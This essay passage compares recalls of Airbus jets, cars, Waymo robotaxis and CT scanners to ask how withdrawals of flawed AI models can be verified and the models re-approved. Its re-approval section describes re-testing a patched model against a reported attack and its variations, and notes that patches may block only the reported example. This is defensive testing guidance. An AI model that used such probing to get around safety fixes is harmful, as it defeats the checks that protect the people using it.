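The case for a stricter test before open release seems stronger for models that would add a serious new danger. Independent checking is very useful, but outside testers can do much of it before the weights are public if the developer gives them enough access. A developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for six months before releasing the weights, so it could still switch the model off if someone found a flaw. Six months would be long enough to catch a flaw like the Fable 5 bypass, which surfaced within three days of release, but not one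 like ROCA, which went unnoticed for about five years.

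## Checking that a withdrawal has worked and approving the model again

A withdrawal works only if people stop using the flawed version, and whoever ordered it needs a way to check that they have. In late 2025 airlines corrected nearly all of about 6,000 Airbus jets in three days, because they could not legally carry passengers in an uncorrected one. American car owners have no duty to get a recalled car repaired before driving it, and about 39% of recalled cars still have the defect 15 months after a repair becomes available. Even a fix that reaches every copy can fail. Waymo updated all its affected driverless cars in November 2025 to make them wait for school buses, but most of the violations that US investigators identified happened after the update.

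### What to count

Four figures together give a reasonable picture of whether a withdrawal is finished:

- The share of known copies that people have fixed, replaced or switched off.
- The time it took to reach half of those copies, and the time to reach nearly all of them (95%, say). Automatic updates can make the first very short while the second drags on for years.
- The number of copies whose status nobody knows.
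- How much people still use the withdrawn version. An unfixed copy on an idle machine does little harm, but one on a busy server may handle thousands of requests a day.

Car recalls have some of the best published figures. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains that the US road-safety agency divides the number of vehicles fixed by the number recalled, excluding those scrapped, stolen, exported or unavailable for some other legitimate reason. If a company recalls 10,000 cars, owners scrap 500 and dealers repair 5,700, the completion rate is 5,700 / 9,500 = 60%. Manufacturers report their counts every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more.

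NHTSA can't verify the repairs or the subtractions, so a manufacturer that wrongly subtracted missing cars would appear to have repaired a larger share of its cars than it had. The same problem would arise with AI models. It is fair to subtract a server whose owner has wiped it, but a server that has merely stopped answering may still be running the flawed model.

### Six thousand jets in three days

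On October 30, 2025, an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Airbus suspected one of the computers that control the aircraft's movements. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, attributes the problem to a software update that had made the computer susceptible. In the worst case, the fault could have strained the aircraft beyond what its structure could bear.

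On November 28 Airbus alerted airlines, and EASA issued an emergency directive that took effect the next day. Airlines had to replace or modify the computer before an affected aircraft's next flight. The only exception was up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. According to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft still needed correcting by December 1.

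The rule behind this result is in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026 and kept its requirements. Nobody may operate an affected aircraft except as the directive allows, so an uncorrected jet could not earn its airline money or endanger passengers. Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* reports that the Colombian airline Avianca stopped taking bookings for dates up to December 8. Some of its aircraft apparently needed more time. If every airline obeyed, the danger to passengers ended on November 29, before most of the repairs were complete.

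Airlines also know which aircraft they own, and the replacement software was ready. The fix essentially reversed the recent update and took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation (2025), though some older aircraft needed new hardware. Regulators would have found it much harder to ground 6,000 jets if Airbus had first had to write and test new software.

The three days cover only the repair. Four weeks had already passed between the JetBlue flight and the alert, presumably while investigators looked for the cause. So most of the exposure window had passed before any airline could act.

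### Cars whose owners have to respond

GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, reports that US federal law bans companies from renting out a recalled car but doesn't require individual owners to have one repaired. By the fifth quarterly report, manufacturers had fixed 61% of the vehicles that major companies recalled between 2010 and 2022.

GAO found that owners often don't respond to recalls because the repair is inconvenient or the defect doesn't seem dangerous. Others never get the recall letter because they have moved or bought the car second-hand. Delays also put people off. When manufacturers offered a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, they eventually fixed roughly 80% of the vehicles, compared with about 50% when the repair took a year. Some of this gap may be due to the huge recalls of Takata airbags, which involved parts shortages and very old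 cars. Manufacturers fixed almost 80% of the Takata vehicles, but only after contacting owners at least monthly and offering loan cars, towing and repairs at home.

An over-the-air software update requires very little effort from the owner, and NHTSA officials told GAO that such recalls have very high completion rates. Two Tesla recalls illustrate the difference between software and physical repairs. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers software that might not detect an unlatched hood. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V276* (2025) covers an accelerator pedal that could get trapped, which presumably needed a repair by hand.

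| Recall | Vehicles | Fixed by first report | Fixed by fifth report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, hood software | 1,849,638 | 89.9% | 98.9% |
| Tesla, trapped pedal | 3,878 | 50.3% | 91.8% |
| Major manufacturers, 2010–2022 | Hundreds of millions | Not published | 61% |

The pedal recall had a far higher completion rate than average, even without a software fix. It was small, and the cars were probably new, so Tesla would have known most of the owners. Across all manufacturers, completion was about 84% for recalls in which every car was at most three years old. Remote updating seems to make the biggest difference in the early months.

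Even in the hood recall, 187,450 cars still needed the fix in October 2024. The number had fallen to 41,685 by January 2025, but 13,006 cars remained unfixed in July 2026. Tesla listed none of them as unreachable, scrapped, stolen or exported, and the figures don't include a reason for the delay.

### A complete recall that didn't solve the problem

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, owns all its cars, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to bring one in for a recall. On May 18, 2026, seven of them drove into freeway lanes closed for construction near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company's filing on the recall, records that Waymo began updating the software on June 16 and by June 29 had updated every car capable of driverless operation. The recall covered 3,871 cars.

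This recall was perfect by the usual measure, and it took two weeks. Five months later Waymo announced another recall, because its cars could still enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that California had already barred the cars from its freeways and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Waymo said the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. The new recall covers 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

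The school-bus recall had a similar result. Waymo's cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights but sometimes set off again too early. By the time Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that December, all the affected cars had the new software. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin from January 2026. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after the remedy date, November 17, 2025 (NHTSA (2026)).

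These counts show that the update didn't solve the problem, but it may still have helped. Suppose a fleet has 10 violations in its first million miles and, after an update, 12 in the next 3 million. Most of the violations came after the update, but the rate fell from 10 per million miles to 4. An investigator needs to know the distance driven as well as the number of violations, and has to consider whether people became more likely to report them.

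Tesla faced similar questions about Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. By the end of 2025 it had fixed 98.8% of the roughly 2 million recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). But NHTSA had already asked in May 2024 for evidence that the recall's software update kept drivers attentive (Drive Tesla's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall* (2024)).

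### Scanners that stay in use

When a medical device is faulty, the manufacturer can fix it where it is, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls a correction, or take it away, which the FDA calls a removal. The FDA can classify either as a recall, so a recalled device may stay in the hospital.

GE HealthCare's 2026 recall of some CT scanners was a correction. On March 26 the company wrote to customers about a potential security vulnerability in a server that works with the scanners. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Revolution Ascend* (2026) lists 25 affected scanners by serial number, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Revolution Apex Select* (2026) lists five more. The company planned to first disable one method of logging in to the server, leaving other methods available, and to install a software update later. Hospitals could keep using the scanners in the meantime if they followed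 certain precautions, and GE HealthCare asked them to return a form confirming that they had received the letter.

The FDA published the records on May 8, six weeks after the letter. The larger recall was still open in late June, so GE HealthCare had not yet corrected every scanner. But "open" could mean that one scanner was waiting for the final update or that all 25 were waiting for the temporary fix. With so few scanners, the FDA could easily publish how many had reached each step.

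A hospital can reasonably be allowed to keep using a scanner while it waits, because cancelling scans can also harm patients. But the hospital then has less reason to hurry than an airline with a grounded jet.

### Which of these advantages AI models have

Four things seem to explain most of the differences between these recalls: a register of every copy, a duty not to use uncorrected copies, a ready replacement and a way to update copies remotely. The Airbus recall had the first three. Most car recalls have an incomplete register and no duty to stop driving, and owners may wait months for parts.

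| Where the model runs | Register of copies | Duty to stop until fixed | Ready replacement | Remote updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Yes | The developer can simply switch it off | Often an older or weaker model | Yes |
| Cloud company's servers | Yes | The cloud company can switch it off | Often another model on the same service | Yes, but each company acts separately |
| Customer's server, with a contract | Usually | Only if the contract or a regulator imposes one | Depends on the contract | Sometimes |
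| Public download | No | Rarely | Users have to find one | Usually not |

The developer of a hosted model controls every copy, as Waymo does with its fleet, so it should be able to fix all of them quickly and then has to show that the fix works. Downloaded copies are harder to trace, like old cars that have changed hands several times, and many of their users were never on any list.

Replacing a withdrawn AI model is often harder than replacing the faulty Airbus software was. Airlines could go back to the earlier software because a recent update had introduced the flaw. An earlier AI model may have the same flaw as its successor, or may be too weak for the work customers now do with the newer one. Testers should therefore check the replacement before anyone needs it.

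### Ten thousand installations

In an invented example, a developer withdraws a model that runs on 10,000 servers. Of these, 7,000 update automatically within a week. Another 2,000 are on the developer's register but need their operators to act on a notice, and each week operators do this for 20% of those still running the model. The last 1,000 are unregistered, and their operators never hear about the withdrawal.

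After w weeks, 2,000 × 0.8^w registered servers are still running the model, plus the 1,000 unregistered ones.

| After | Registered servers left | All servers left | Unregistered share of those left | Completion rate, all servers | Completion rate, registered only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1,600 | 2,600 | 38% | 74.0% | 82.2% |
| 4 weeks | 819 | 1,819 | 55% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 12 weeks | 137 | 1,137 | 88% | 88.6% | 98.5% |

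The withdrawal reaches half of all servers in the first week but never quite reaches 90%. From the fourth week on, most of the servers still running the model are unregistered. After 12 weeks, the developer could still report 98.5% completion, because that is the rate among the servers it knows about.

Better notices help mainly at the start. If 40% of the remaining registered servers responded each week instead of 20%, 1,259 servers would be left after four weeks instead of 1,819. After 12 weeks the difference would be smaller, with 1,004 left instead of 1,137. By then the developer would do more good by looking for unregistered copies, for instance through hosting sites, suppliers' lists of components or an appeal in the trade press.

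A real developer wouldn't know that there were 1,000 unregistered servers, but it could estimate the number with the method that Kim and colleagues used to count abused certificates. Suppose an independent survey finds 200 servers that had the model, 180 of which are among the 9,000 on the register. The estimated total is 9,000 × 200 / 180 = 10,000. Organizations that answer surveys are probably more likely to register, so the true total may be higher.

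The developer also has to confirm that the registered servers reject the old version. It could add the hash of a harmless test file to the blocklist and try to load the file on each server. Any server that loads it is not checking the blocklist or has an outdated copy of it. This test shows whether blocking works, but the servers' logs are better evidence of whether anyone is still using the withdrawn model.

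### Approving the model again

When the laboratory that withdrew its approval of a patient-notes model receives a repaired version, it should start by repeating the reported attack and trying variations that the developer hasn't seen. Even if testers try 300 variations chosen at random and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better than this, because they learn from each failure.

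The laboratory should then repeat its original tests, since a fix can break something else. Waymo's June update makes a car slow down when it detects a possible construction zone, so testers would want to measure how often it slows by mistake on an open freeway. Fable 5's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests. A patient-notes model that has learned to ignore suspicious instructions might also leave out a doctor's genuine warning about an allergy.

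Next, the model can return to a small group of users. If 20 hospitals each summarize 100 notes a day, they will produce 28,000 summaries in two weeks. If the fix has introduced an error that affects one note in 10,000, the trial has a 94% chance of producing at least one example, though someone still has to notice it. The trial is poor evidence of security, because the hospital staff aren't trying to manipulate the model. Specialist testers should keep attacking the model while the trial runs.

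A limited return also gives the developer time to investigate. In one hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company keeps its cap on prompts for several months while it identifies the people who misused the model and adds further restrictions and tracking. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend a review after each incident, with outside help if the incident was severe and other companies' models are likely to have the same problem.

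Before the general release, the laboratory should publish why it withdrew approval, what has changed and what it tested, so that hospitals can judge whether the tests match their own use of the model. EASA took comments on the draft of its revised A320 directive for two weeks in April 2026. It had time to do this because the emergency directive was already protecting passengers.

Finally, the new approval has to identify the repaired version exactly. EASA lists the flawed and acceptable computers by part number and forbids airlines to reinstall a flawed one after the repair. It also accepts later versions that Airbus has cleared, so airlines don't have to keep using the old software that fixed the problem. The laboratory could do the same by signing the repaired model's hashes, recording the version of any classifier it depends on and keeping the flawed model's hashes on the blocklist.

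### Withdrawals in name only

The flawed version of a model sometimes stays in use after a company announces its withdrawal. It may continue under another name, as WizardLM-2 did on OctoAI's service, but comparing hashes would reveal an exact copy.

A patch may block only the example in the original report. Testers can check by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or language of a request. If the flaw comes back, the developer has only taught the model to recognize the reported example. It is also a bad sign if the developer won't name the repaired version, or if its completion rate for the withdrawal leaves out copies whose status is unknown.

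Temporary measures that a company treats as a solution are the hardest to judge. In April 2026, after its cars had driven into flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. In its acknowledgement of the recall, NHTSA (2026) recorded these changes as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file a description of the final one. Separating interim from final remedies makes it harder for a company to present a temporary fix as a completed repair.

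The safety researcher Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, argues that Waymo has repeatedly relied on quick fixes for too long. Six of its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved how its cars dealt with known closures and then lifted the restrictions. In May, seven more cars drove into closed lanes near San Francisco. Koopman sees the same pattern with flooded roads and school buses, and points out that all three recalls came only after prominent news stories. This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the recalls.

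Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. If so, taking them all off the road until every fix was perfect could lead to more injuries, but that is a weak reason to resume the kind of driving that had just gone wrong. In May Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than five weeks while they continued to work on city streets. It could have done the same in April until it had tested the fix on closures that weren't on its maps.
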